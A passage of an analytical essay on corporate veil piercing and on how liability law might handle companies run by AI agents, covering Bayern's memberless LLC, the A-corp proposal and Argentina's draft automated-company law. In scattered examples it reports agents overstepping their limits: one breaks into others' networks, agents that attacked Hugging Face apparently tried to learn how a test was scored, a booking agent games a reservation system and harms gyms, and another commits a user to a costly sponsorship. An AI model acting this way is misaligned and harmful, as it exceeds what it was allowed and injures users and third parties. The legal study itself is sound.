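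The Supreme Court held that both courts were wrong about the law. A parent is not liable for its subsidiary's acts just because it controls the subsidiary, as parents normally do. The government has to pierce the corporate veil to hold it liable for those acts. But a parent that runs the plant itself is liable for its own conduct, even if the veil is not pierced. It must have managed or directed work connected with the waste, or decisions about complying with environmental rules. The Court sent the case back so that the lower courts could examine CPC's dealings with the plant. The law firm Reed Smith (1998) told its clients that the ruling restricted when parents would be liable.

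Direct liability gives a parent a reason to stay out of safety decisions, because it risks becoming an operator if it sends its best environmental expert to the plant and is probably safe if it stays away. Kanojia, in *Fiduciary Black Boxes*, suggests a duty that would have the opposite effect for AI. If a company's AI system did something that would breach a human officer's duties, the court would presume that the directors had been negligent unless they proved that they had set up proper controls and escalation procedures. Directors who stayed away would have no such proof. Shareholders would keep their protection, because the duty would belong to the directors. However, directors normally owe such duties to the company, so a stranger harmed by the system could not usually enforce them.

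### Counting the cases

Thompson found that courts held owners liable for their company's debts ("pierced the corporate veil") in 40% of 1,583 reported cases decided up to 1985. The rate was 42% in the 779 contract cases and 31% in the 226 tort cases, where the victim typically had no agreement with the company. Most scholars had expected the opposite, because accident victims, unlike lenders, can't protect themselves.

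Oh found that courts made owners pay in almost 49% of 2,908 cases decided up to 2006. Tort claims succeeded more often than contract claims, although by less than the theory would suggest, and fraud claims did best among civil claims. Oh suspects that Thompson's earlier study found contract claims ahead because of how it categorized cases. Thompson put each case under a single heading and had no heading for fraud, so a seller's lie about a company's finances would usually have counted as a contract case. But when Thompson left out the contract cases that involved misrepresentation, contract claims still succeeded more often than tort claims. The two studies also searched the legal databases differently, and the databases had grown by the time of Oh's study.

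Two pairs of law students applied Thompson's method to later decades. Hodge and Sachs studied 228 cases from 1986 to 1995 and found that courts made owners pay in 36% of tort cases and 31% of contract cases. McPherson and Raja studied 236 cases from 1996 to 2005 and found 15% in tort and 31% in contract. If tort cases made up the same share as in Thompson's sample, each tort figure rests on about 33 decisions, and three opposite rulings would have moved it by nine points. Overall rates also vary. FBT Gibbons' *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*, a law firm's summary, lists a study by John Matheson that found 32%. The counts therefore don't establish whether accident victims do better or worse than lenders.

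Published opinions are also a small part of what happens in court. Boyd and Hoffman (2010), in *Disputing Limited Liability*, used the dockets of several hundred federal trial-court cases, which also record lawsuits that never led to an opinion. Like Thompson, they found more piercing where the two sides had dealt with each other voluntarily. They were surprised to find that plaintiffs did worse before more liberal judges. They write that defendants can do "very little, apart from being very big," to protect themselves.

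### Is there order in the reasons?

Thompson also recorded the reasons that courts gave. The table shows how often a court pierced after mentioning that a particular sign was present.

| What the court found | Cases | Share pierced |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 169 | 94% |
| Owner's and company's affairs intertwined | 63 | 86% |
| Too little capital | 120 | 73% |
| Formalities ignored | 151 | 67% |
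| Owner dominated the company | 551 | 57% |
| Same directors as the owner's other company | 152 | 43% |

The order makes sense, since lying to a creditor is worse than sharing directors. But the percentages probably exaggerate how predictable the outcomes were. Judges write their reasons after deciding, and a judge who has decided to make the owner pay has good reason to mention the owner's lies. An owner also can't know in advance which facts a judge will find.

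A company's lack of capital matters less than the textbooks suggest. Courts mentioned it in only 13% of the tort cases and 19% of the contract cases in which they pierced the corporate veil.

Jonathan Macey and Joshua Mitts, in *Finding Order in the Morass* (2014), argued that courts really pierce the corporate veil for three purposes: to carry out the aims of a statute, to stop owners from obtaining credit by misrepresentation, and to protect the orderly division of a bankrupt company's property. They tested this by using software to find patterns in the wording of 9,380 opinions. The three purposes predicted outcomes better than the usual list of factors did, and thin capital explained outcomes poorly. Like Thompson's table, their method has the weakness of relying on what judges wrote.

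In *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?*, Gevurtz (2025) examined the facts of more than 300 decisions from almost four years in which courts had allowed piercing, rather than relying on the judges' stated reasons. In about three-quarters of the cases, the facts could support a finding that the owners had deceived creditors or siphoned off the company's money. This is good evidence that piercing isn't random, but the test was generous because such a finding only had to be rational. Gevurtz also left out the cases in which courts refused to pierce. If many of those owners had siphoned money too, the courts were still treating similar cases differently.

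### What reported cases can't show

None of these rates measures how often the threat of piercing works. When both sides can predict the result, they usually settle or never go to court, so judges mostly see the doubtful cases. George Priest and Benjamin Klein (1984) showed that this can keep success rates near 50% whatever the law is. The invented figures below describe 1,000 victims of companies that can't pay, under a strong law and a weak one.

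| | Strong law | Feeble law |
|---|---|---|
| Victim never sues the owner | 600 | 890 |
| Owner settles and pays | 300 | 10 |
| Court makes the owner pay | 40 | 40 |
| Court protects the owner | 60 | 60 |
| Success rate in reported cases | 40% | 40% |
| Victims whom owners pay | 340 | 50 |

Thompson's 40% figure is consistent with either column of the table. The table also leaves out owners who bought more insurance because they feared a lawsuit. The opposite mistake is possible too. Judge Richard Posner remarked that someone who read only veil-piercing cases would think companies were linked together to mislead creditors.

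Thompson knew about the selection problem and thought it was modest. The piercing rate hardly differed between state and federal courts, between trial and appeals courts, or from one decade to the next, which suggested to him that the same sort of case kept reaching judges. But selection would also produce a steady rate, so the steady rate doesn't show that the problem is modest.

### Do owners respond to the shield?

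To find out whether limited liability changes how companies behave, researchers have to look at what companies do outside court. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) studied American industries between 1967 and 1980, when companies were facing more claims for illnesses that appear decades after exposure to a dangerous substance. A large company that does hazardous work itself puts all its assets at risk, but if it buys the work from a small company, the victims can collect only what the small company has. Ringleb and Wiggins therefore expected the number of small companies to grow faster in industries where workers had more contact with hazardous substances. They found that it did, and estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small companies in the American economy by about 20%.

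The figure is large, but dangerous industries may have split into smaller companies for reasons other than avoiding lawsuits, and comparing industries can't fully separate these motives. Big plants faced stronger unions and, after 1970, a new federal workplace-safety agency, so a small contractor could be cheaper even if nobody ever sued. The study shows that work moved to small companies, but not that those companies were more careless.

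The *Bestfoods* decision gave researchers a better way to measure how a parent company's liability affects its subsidiaries' pollution. Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent was liable for that pollution. In some regions a parent that controlled its subsidiary might have to pay, while in others it was better protected. The Supreme Court then imposed one legal test nationwide, which increased protection for parents in the first group of regions and changed little in the second. Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021) compared emissions from subsidiaries' plants in the two groups before and after the ruling. For example, if emissions had risen by 9% where parents gained protection and by 2% where the law changed little, this method would attribute the seven-point difference to the decision.

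Stronger protection raised toxic emissions by an estimated 5% to 9%. The plants did not seem to be producing more, but they were investing less in equipment and methods that reduce pollution, as one would expect if their parent companies no longer feared the clean-up bill.

Plants report their own emissions to the federal inventory that such studies use, so a parent facing less liability might have reported more fully. The fall in investment counts against that explanation. Another change in the same regions at the same time could also explain the results, but it would have had to affect subsidiaries in particular. The study is the best evidence that limited liability weakens precautions, but it covers large companies whose lawyers read Supreme Court decisions, so it is weak evidence about how a hobbyist would respond. It also can't show whether parents responded to a narrower law or to a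 clearer one, because *Bestfoods* made the law both.

### Rules that could replace piercing

Legislators could require every company to have a certain amount of money. Germany requires €25,000 to form its standard private company. The sum is the same for a bakery and a chemicals dealer, and the company may spend it on rent the following month. It would cover less than 2% of a $2 million data leak. In 1999 the European Court of Justice made it easier to trade at home through a company registered in another member state. Tens of thousands of Europeans then avoided minimums like Germany's by registering companies in Britain, which had none for private companies. In 2008 Germany introduced a version of its private company that people can start with one euro.

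Compulsory insurance fits the risk better, because a policy can pay far more than the premium costs and the insurer has a reason to check how the company behaves. Its main weakness is that inflation erodes the required minimum. The $10,000 that Carlton's companies carried was worth about $100,000 in today's money, but New York's minimum for injuring one person with an ordinary car was still only $25,000 in 2025. If courts treat the minimum as all that an owner has to provide, as Fuld did, victims bear the loss. The requirement also has to be enforced, since about one American driver in seven is uninsured.

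Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), would change who pays instead of how much the company must hold. If a company can't pay its tort victims, each shareholder would owe a share of the shortfall in proportion to the shares held:

shareholder's payment = fraction of shares owned × (damages − company's assets)

For the start-up with $20,000 and a $2 million leak, an owner with 60% of the shares would owe $1,188,000 and an investor with 1% would owe $19,800. Since no shareholder pays for another, investors still don't need to know how rich the others are, and shares can trade at one price. Lenders and suppliers would get nothing extra, because they can bargain for their own protection. To stop shareholders from escaping the duty by selling as soon as trouble appeared, Hansmann and Kraakman would generally place it on those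 who held shares when the victims sued or when managers first learned that claims were very likely.

Joseph Grundfest replied in 1992 that shares in dangerous companies would end up with investors whom American courts can't reach, or who have no assets to seize. Janet Cooper Alexander doubted that a state court could order payment from thousands of shareholders who live elsewhere. Both objections are weaker for a start-up with three founders, which is also the kind of company most likely to run out of money.

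California had a similar rule until 1931. Shareholders owed their proportional share of the company's debts, to lenders as well as accident victims, for three years after the company incurred them. Thompson found it uncertain how often creditors used this right. Mark Weinstein later studied share prices around the time the rule ended and found no sign that investors valued the change, so proportional liability may cost investors less than its critics fear.

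Bank shareholders in the United States once faced an even simpler rule. If a national bank failed, they could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. Some exchanged their bank shares for shares in a holding company, which then owned the bank but lacked the money to pay. In *Anderson v. Abbott* (1944), the Supreme Court made the holding company's shareholders pay, although the trial court had found that they acted in good faith. If judges had looked only at who formally owned the bank's shares, shareholders could have used holding companies to avoid the rule.

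Thompson doubts that legislators could write a precise rule for piercing, because investors and their lawyers would plan around it, as people do with other thresholds. Most American states have a bright-line limit on the dividends a company may pay, but courts have still needed piercing to deal with owners who leave their companies without assets. Texas has made part of the doctrine more rule-like. In 1986 its highest court allowed piercing for conduct that fell short of deliberate fraud. Three years later the legislature required contract creditors to prove actual fraud for the owner's personal benefit and barred them from relying on a company's failure to follow corporate formalities. It left tort victims under the old standard.

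### How much doubt remains

After a century of cases, outcomes are predictable at the extremes. Thompson's sample contained nine attempts to pierce the veil of a company with publicly traded shares, and all nine failed. Oh also found piercing only in companies with few owners. Someone who buys shares on a stock exchange can therefore treat limited liability as a rule. At the other extreme, an owner who lies to creditors is very likely to have to pay.

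Between the extremes, precedent has helped much less than defenders of standards would expect. When a company had a single owner, courts in Thompson's sample pierced the corporate veil almost exactly half the time. The sample contains about 40 cases a year from the 1960s and about 80 a year from 1980 to 1985. The number of American companies roughly doubled over that period, so cases per company stayed about level. If judges had been making the law clearer, that rate should have fallen, because more disputes would have ended before a judgment. The recession of 2008 doesn't seem to have changed much either. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen (2015) reviewed 30 years of cases in *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* and could not conclude that it had.

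Courts weigh many facts at once when they decide whether owners must pay, so a decision about one owner's bank accounts rarely settles the next case. Judges also describe their decisions in metaphors, which a later judge can apply to almost any small company. A standard becomes clearer with use only if courts explain which facts mattered and the same facts come up again.

The vagueness of the law probably hurts honest owners less than its critics suggest. When courts in Thompson's sample noted that there was no misrepresentation, they refused to pierce the corporate veil in 92% of cases. Owners can keep a separate bank account and deal truthfully with creditors at little expense. Boyd and Hoffman may still be right to be pessimistic about lawsuits, since a creditor can sue an owner who keeps tidy accounts, and the owner may pay to settle even a weak claim. Nobody has measured how many people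 this risk deters from starting a business.

Accident victims have more reason to complain than creditors do. A creditor who relied on a lie can use it as evidence, but most victims had never heard of the company before the accident, so they must argue about control, bookkeeping and capital. Only 12 of Thompson's 226 tort cases mention a shortage of capital, and the court held the owners liable in nine of those. Owners can learn from the cases to keep separate accounts and tell lenders the truth, but the cases give little guidance on how much money to set aside for people the company might injure.

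## Should AI agents be run inside limited liability companies, and when should owners lose protection?

When courts decide whether to pierce the corporate veil, they look at what the owner did, such as lying to a lender or emptying the company's account. If AI agents run the company, the owner may have done almost nothing. Some lawyers think American law does not require such a company to have an owner.

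### A company with nobody in charge

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that anyone can put a computer program in control of an ordinary limited liability company (LLC). Someone registers an LLC and becomes its only member (owner). The member adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, that commits the company to do whatever the program decides, and then resigns. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue.

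The resignation is the doubtful step, because many state laws dissolve an LLC that has gone 90 days without members. Bayern argued that an operating agreement could override this, but the lawyer Matthew Scherer has disputed that reading. A member could avoid the problem by staying on and never interfering, but the LLC would then have an owner whom a victim could try to find.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepted Bayern's argument and found the result alarming. LoPucki argued that algorithms can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, so the problem is much wider than the American LLC. A program that controls one company can form others and put other programs in charge of them. People who dealt with these companies might not know that no human was involved. LoPucki expected such companies to do best at crime, because police can't arrest a program and the threat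 of prison doesn't deter it.

Governments would struggle to stop this. Most American states register companies without finding out who controls them, and a company that dislikes one state's law can move to another. States also compete for registration fees, which makes them reluctant to ask questions. Congress tried to end this anonymity in 2021 by requiring companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. LoPucki's warning about crime is still a prediction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a well-known laboratory, so that attack doesn't show whether the prediction is right.

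A company without members is a bad defendant even if it never commits a crime, because it has no owners whom a court could make pay by piercing the veil. A victim could sue whoever started the program for negligence, but would first have to find that person.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues start from a similar company and try to make it accountable for harm. In their example, set in 2030, a Claude app offers to speed up a user's home internet, and the user taps "Yes". The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and works with a group of cheap open-source agents that examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI comes to the house, because it has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

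Under their proposal, agents would act through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Identifiable humans would have to own it, and a public register would link them to the company. The owners would give an AI manager a digital certificate, which works like a signature that nobody can forge. The manager could delegate part of its power to other agents, for example by letting one spend up to $500. Every act on the company's behalf would have to carry the certificate. A seller who received a signed order could hold the company to it, even if a sub-agent had exceeded its authority.

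Arbel and colleagues would make limited liability the default. Owners would still be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented, and victims would sue them under existing doctrines, such as liability for the owner's own negligence. Arbel and colleagues are also open to wider veil piercing.

They give two reasons for the design. The simpler one is that somebody has to be able to trace an agent's act to a human being, much as banks must know who their customers are. The more controversial one is that the law should influence the agents themselves, because agents make many decisions that no human reviews. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, for instance, thinks the key question is instead how to divide rights and duties among human beings.

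Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal, and that the A-corp would own both. A manager would therefore share control only with agents that had the same goals, and would keep checking on them. Companies that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. The surviving companies would each come to behave like a single actor with stable aims. Paying damages would get in the way of those aims, so the agents in charge would take precautions even if none of them cared about the law.

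The certificate works best when the other party checks it. A bank can refuse an unsigned payment, but the gym's booking system never checked who was cancelling a place. An agent that breaks into a network doesn't need to sign anything. Under the proposal, an act without the certificate is not legally the A-corp's act. That makes sense for contracts, but for break-ins the law would need some other way to connect the agent to its company. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption won't be enough and discuss legal mandates.

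### Would anybody take precautions?

Because an A-corp keeps limited liability as the default, its owners would still have little incentive to prevent harm. Suppose the start-up with $20,000 in the bank runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of leaking data and costing strangers $2 million. A safeguard that costs $3,000 a year would prevent the leak. It is well worth buying, because the expected harm is $20,000 a year. But the company can lose only $20,000, so its own expected loss is $200 a year, and it won't buy the safeguard. A company that cares only about money will buy it if:

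assets at stake > yearly cost of the safeguard ÷ fall in the yearly chance of harm

Here the company must have more than $300,000 at stake before it has enough reason to be careful. That amount would cover only 15% of the victims' losses, so a capital requirement can make a company careful and still leave its victims mostly uncompensated.

The company's future profits also count, because creditors can take over the business. If those profits are worth $400,000 today, the expected loss rises to $4,200 a year and the safeguard is worth buying. The strongest argument for the A-corp is that its manager would be protecting everything the company might later earn. That argument is much weaker if the agents can abandon the company and start another. A human founder loses customers and reputation when a company fails, but an AI manager could open a new company the next day with the same software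 and customer list, and the penalty would fall on a company with nothing left in it.

It is also unclear whether agents respond to sanctions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem mainly to have been trying to learn how a test was scored, and a claim for damages months later would not have affected that goal. Many agents, like the open-source ones in the internet example, hold no money and stop running when their task ends. An agent that managed one company for years would be closer to what Arbel and colleagues describe, but their prediction about how it would behave is untested.

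The argument that bad companies disappear also has a gap, because competition removes companies that waste money, and a company loses no money by harming strangers who never sue. If victims can't tell that an agent harmed them, a careless A-corp will have lower costs than a careful one and may outlast it.

### Argentina's automated company

The Argentine executive's draft *Ley General de Sociedades*, dated 28 May 2026, would replace the country's 1972 company law and let AI agents run companies. Article 14 defines an "automated company" as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other people for its ordinary work. Such a company would have to include "Automatizada" in its name and would be liable to others, with its own assets, for harm its agents cause.

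Article 14 doesn't mention fault, so it reads like strict liability, but a court could also take it to mean only that the company pays whatever the ordinary law of damages requires. Strict liability would help victims in cases like the Singapore hypothetical, where everybody might have taken reasonable care. Neither reading helps victims recover losses beyond the company's assets. Article 14 sets no minimum capital and requires no insurance or logs, and Article 18 limits the owners' liability to what they promised to invest.

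Article 3, an open standard, provides a way round that limit. A court may disregard the company if somebody used it for purposes foreign to a company, to break the law, to violate public order or good faith, or to frustrate other people's rights. The victim doesn't have to prove any intention to defraud or harm. The court can then make the company's owners or the people who control it pay. This goes further than Texas law on contract debts, which requires actual fraud. But courts must apply the exception restrictively and only to the case before them, and the article doesn't mention thin capital. A judge could decide that a company with $20,000 and access to thousands of medical records frustrates the rights of its victims, or that it is a small company that had bad luck.

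The draft is tougher on companies whose main and continuing business is criminal. The court dissolves such a company, and its owners are liable for its debts unless they prove good faith. This partly addresses LoPucki's worry, although an owner who never looked at what the agents were doing might well claim good faith.

### What the promoter owes

Articles 258 to 265 create a separate type of company for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO is a group whose rules run as software, often on a blockchain, and whose members hold digital tokens instead of shares. The founding document must identify the software and name a "promoter", the person who signs it and sets up the company. The software must let only identified people hold tokens. If it can't do so within six months of registration, the DAO loses its registration.

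Under Article 262 of the draft bill, the promoter owes the costs of forming and registering the company. Once registration is complete, the company takes over these costs and releases the promoter. If the DAO leaks customer data in its second year, the promoter is therefore not liable as its promoter. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) is inconsistent on this point. It first describes the bill as keeping a human liable for the company's debts, but later explains that the promoter's unlimited liability covers obligations at formation, which is closer to Article 262.

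The DAO's human legal representative pays only for harm that results from deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of their powers, or a breach of the law, the company's rules or their instructions. The DAO pays for all other harm out of its own assets, including harm that its software causes automatically.

Stanciuc also describes a company with no shareholders. Article 1 requires at least one person who promises to contribute, so the draft doesn't create Bayern's memberless company. But that person can be another company, and a single-owner company can own another single-owner company, so the nearest human may be several companies removed.

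### Critics, supporters and the vote

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, told the Senate on 24 June that there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe than others, as Ybarra (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reports objections to the bill about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs. Lawyers worried most about how a court could find proof and attribute intention and responsibility when a business has no human operators, which Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) calls the most delicate legal point in the bill. Critics quoted by the news agency EFE warned of a "laboratory of artificial impunity", as ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*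 (2026) reports. The draft makes the company the legal person and the agents only its tools, although the same article describes the bill as giving legal personality to AI.

The government gave way on one point in August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that automated companies would need somebody responsible for them. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) calls the change radical and describes it as applying to DAOs. But the May draft already required DAOs to have a human representative, so the change matters more for automated companies in general.

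Requiring a responsible party may also matter less than it sounds. Bullrich spoke of "physical" people being responsible, but also said the management should include at least one legal entity competent to control automated systems. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) likewise reports that the responsible party could be a person or a legal entity. If a company can be the responsible party, the owner of an automated company with $20,000 in assets could appoint a second company with $20,000. Victims could then sue both companies but recover at most $40,000 in total.

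The bill was still in a Senate committee in late August, and the government did not expect a floor vote before the second week of September. EFE still described it as a bill on 27 September, and there seems to have been no vote by early December.

### Fixed conditions

The idea of recognising machines in law, subject to conditions, predates the Argentine bill. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider registration, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund for advanced robots, and perhaps a status of "electronic person" in the long run. More than 150 experts opposed that status in an open letter in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament rejected legal personality for AI. Gerhard Wagner, a German law professor, argued in 2019 that such a status would leave victims with the losses unless the law also required minimum capital or insurance.

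A rival bill in Argentina's lower house shows how conditions like these might work for companies. Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* recognises automated companies with limited liability but requires each to name a human resident of Argentina who is responsible for its compliance. If the post stays empty for 30 days, the owners and managers who tolerated the vacancy become personally liable for obligations that arose during the vacancy. Their protection returns when they fill the post, but only for obligations that arise afterwards.

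This rule is clear. If the responsible person resigns and the agent leaks data ten days later, owners who appoint a successor on day 29 of the vacancy keep their protection, but owners who wait until day 31 owe the whole loss. The rule gives owners a strong reason to act within the month, but their protection doesn't depend on whether the successor understands the agent or whether the vacancy contributed to the leak.

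The bill treats anonymity more severely. A DAO that doesn't identify its real owners has no limited liability, and if nobody can identify them, everyone who governed it in practice or profited from it is liable without limit. Automated companies must also keep records that let a court reconstruct important decisions, and those above a certain size or risk must insure against harm to others. But the articles on records and insurance don't take away limited liability from owners who ignore them. A legislature that wanted owners to lose limited liability when insurance lapses would have to add that rule.

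Each condition for losing protection fails in its own way:

| Condition | Type | What a court has to find out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registered human | Fixed | Whether the register has a name in it | The owners register somebody with no money or knowledge |
| Capital below a set sum | Fixed | What the company held on a certain date | The sum may have nothing to do with the danger |
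| Lapsed insurance | Fixed | The dates on the policy | A lapse of one day exposes an owner who is otherwise careful |
| Missing logs | Fixed | Whether the logs exist | Complete logs may record a dangerous agent |
| Too little capital for the risk | Open | How large the risk looked beforehand | New kinds of agent have no record of claims |
| Ignored warnings | Open | Who knew what, and when | The warning may have reached only an agent |

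Lawmakers can soften the fixed conditions without making them vague. As in the rule on vacancies, an owner could lose protection only for harm that occurs while the insurance is missing. An owner whose policy lapsed for a day in March would still be protected if a leak occurred in June.

### Open conditions

The open conditions address what victims care about, but they are hard to apply to agents. An insurer can estimate what a taxi company will owe in a typical year because records of taxi accidents go back more than a century. Nobody has comparable figures for an agent that manages customer records, so a judge deciding whether $20,000 was enough would be especially prone to hindsight bias.

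The rival bill removes protection from owners of its new single-owner companies for undercapitalisation only if it is fraudulent. Owners also lose protection for mixing their money with the company's or using the company to defraud people. An owner who honestly misjudged the risk stays protected, and so does one who never thought about it, which is probably the more common failing among people who run agents.

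A test based on ignored warnings avoids guessing about the size of the risk. If three customers complain that an agent has opened other people's files and the owner does nothing, the owner's fault is easy to see. But with an AI manager, the complaints may go to the agent that answers the company's email. The law normally treats what an employee learns at work as known to the employer, but the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law on people who act for others, says that a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense. Unless the law counts a message to the company's software as a message to its owners, owners could avoid warnings by not reading the company's email.

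### Fifty companies, one owner

Suppose one person runs 50 agents and puts each in its own company with $20,000. Forming the companies would be easy under the government's draft, which would require the registry to enter a simplified company within 24 hours. The agents work together. Some look for customer databases, others log in, and one copies the files, causing a $2 million leak.

If the law requires $20,000 of capital, a named human and complete logs, all 50 companies can comply. The victims collect $20,000, which is 1% of their loss, from the company that copied the files. If the logs show that five companies took part, the victims might collect $100,000. If a court treated all 50 companies as one business, as New York's highest court thought possible for the ten taxi companies, the victims would get $1 million but still could not collect from the owner's other property.

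The same split would defeat an insurance requirement that applies only above a certain size, unless the law counted companies under common control together. The rival bill partly does this. It requires business groups to register their whole structure and the human at the top, and states that belonging to a group doesn't dilute responsibility. The remedy depends on finding the common owner, who could register the companies in friends' names or in several countries.

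Open conditions work better when an owner splits one business among many companies. A judge can see that one person controlled 50 thinly funded companies doing a single job and can ask why the business needed so many. Article 3 of the government's draft would suit such a case, because the victims could argue that the owner used the companies to frustrate their rights without having to prove that the owner intended to. But a decision might take years, and the owner could spend the money in the meantime.

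### Fifty companies, fifty owners

Now suppose that 50 strangers each own one of the companies, and the agents find one another and cooperate, as the agents in OpenAI's tests did. No owner controlled the others or received a warning. Each put $20,000 into what looked like a small booking business. A judge would find few facts to which the open conditions could apply, and making one owner pay $2 million would ruin that person for conduct much like that of the other 49.

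Compulsory insurance works much better in this case. If each company has a $100,000 policy and ten of them took part, the policies provide $1 million for the victims, half their loss. If all 50 took part, the policies provide $5 million, more than enough. This assumes that the law makes every company whose agent contributed liable for the harm, and that the policies cover agents acting together. Insurers, who already fear many simultaneous claims, might resist covering agents acting together.

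The victims would also need to know which companies took part, so logs matter more here than capital. A careless company has a reason to lose its logs, since it could lose $20,000 and its insurance cover because of them. If the penalty for missing logs were only a small fine, the company might be better off deleting them. If owners lost their limited liability when logs were missing, each owner could face a claim for $2 million, so they would have good reason to keep the logs even when they showed that the company was to blame.

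## How could rules and standards be combined for AI agents?

A log can show which companies' agents took part in a data leak, but a court still needs a test for whether those companies should pay. Legal scholars disagree about how much new law this requires. Some would adjust the existing standards slightly. Others would set written conditions for agents, and lawmakers would then have to decide what a company gains by meeting them.

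### What scholars would change

Herbosch would change the least, because agents resemble other complicated products and tort law has already handled similar difficulties in fields like medicine. One adjustment Herbosch proposes is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a crack in a bottle, for which the maker is liable no matter how careful it was. Suppose a developer trained a booking agent only on records in which people changed their own bookings, so the agent never learned to check whose booking it was changing. If the agent then changed a stranger's booking, the victim would not have to describe a better design, as the usual test for a design defect requires. A judge would still have to decide what data was adequate, so some of the vagueness would remain.

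*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) deals with laws that depend on intent, like the statute on computer intrusion. An agent has no intentions, so a company could escape such laws by giving the work to software. Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would judge the people behind it by whether they designed, trained and used it reasonably. Replacing a person with a program would not reduce the care owed, so a financial adviser who owes clients the highest standard of care would still owe it after handing the work to an agent.

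Ayres and Balkin argue that tests of what a person actually thought exist mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats sent online, the US Supreme Court required proof that the speaker had some understanding of the messages' threatening effect, partly so that other people would not censor themselves for fear of prosecution. A program has no freedom to protect and does not censor itself. The company that sells it can still withdraw it for fear of liability, and Ayres and Balkin rely on the flexibility of negligence to limit that effect.

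*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws guidance from agency law, the law on people who act for others, but does not apply it directly to software. Employers must take care in choosing, training and supervising the people who act for them, and Kolt suggests a comparable duty for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. To decide which company should pay for a harm, Kolt would ask which of them could have prevented it and which has the money to repair it. The SAFE AI Act draft would instead settle this question with a rule naming the developer. Kolt also finds agency law a poor guide in places. It limits liability to foreseeable harm, which may not suit software that behaves unpredictably. It expects more of agents with special skills, so large developers might avoid building specialised agents and leave that work to smaller firms with less money for safety.

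Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts rely mainly on the log of what the user and the agent did. In one case, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao compares him to the client of an independent contractor. The client chooses the result but not the method, and is usually not liable for the contractor's wrongs. Yao therefore argues that liability should pass to the developer or deployer that let the agent commit large sums without asking. If an agent abandons the user's goal and pursues another, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable.

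Kolt warns that if liability depends on control, an operator could avoid it by controlling its agent as little as possible. Yao's test avoids much of this problem because a missing check counts against whoever built or deployed the agent. It is harder to apply to Andrew, who was both user and deployer. As a user he could say that he chose only the result, but as a deployer he would have to answer for the missing check. Yao would look at how much freedom Andrew knowingly gave the agent and whether he ignored warning signs.

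Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard requires four features. The agent must describe any high-risk act and get confirmation before doing it. An act is high-risk if it is irreversible, is financially or legally significant, or affects other people. The agent must also show how certain its advice is and where it came from, and check from time to time that it is still pursuing the user's goal. Finally, somebody must keep a log that nobody can secretly alter. A court could check whether these features exist without judging the agent's output, and missing or selective logs would count against the company that controlled them. Yao accepts that nobody has tested the standard, that users may get used to confirming everything, and that a liable company may have no money. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) also treats an agent's safety features as evidence of how careful the people behind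 it were, but under its approach a court would weigh that evidence afterwards instead of checking it against a fixed list.

Weil proposes the largest change in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two gaps in American law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages. Courts already impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category. Punitive damages would address harm too large for any company to pay for.

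### One booking agent and one list of conditions

Suppose a legislature sets three conditions for AI booking agents: a person must confirm any irreversible action, no agent may spend more than $500 without asking, and the deployer must keep a complete log. A small company with $50,000 in assets runs an agent for 500 customers and meets all three.

The customers want guaranteed places in popular fitness classes. Like Andrew's agent, this one discovers that the booking system accepts reservations months further ahead than it should. It reserves every class each customer might attend and releases the spare places an hour before the class starts. The reservations are free and anyone can cancel them, so no condition applies. Each customer's log contains only a modest number of bookings, but together they fill the classes at 40 small gyms. Other members find everything full and leave. Each gym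 loses $10,000 before anybody notices the cause, for a total of $400,000.

Many courts refuse claims for lost business when nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. If the court allows such a claim here and the gyms sue only the deployer, how much of the $400,000 they recover depends on what legal benefit a company gets for meeting the conditions.

Suppose that after this case, a similar company faces a 5% chance each year of causing the same loss, and that a $2,000-a-year program limiting how many places its agent can hold would prevent it. The expected harm is $20,000 a year, so the program is well worth having. But the company has only $50,000 to lose, and it may not have to pay at all. If it cares only about money, it will buy the program only if its chance of having to pay after an accident is above 80%, since 5% × 80% × $50,000 is $2,000.

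### A minimum, with reasonable care above it

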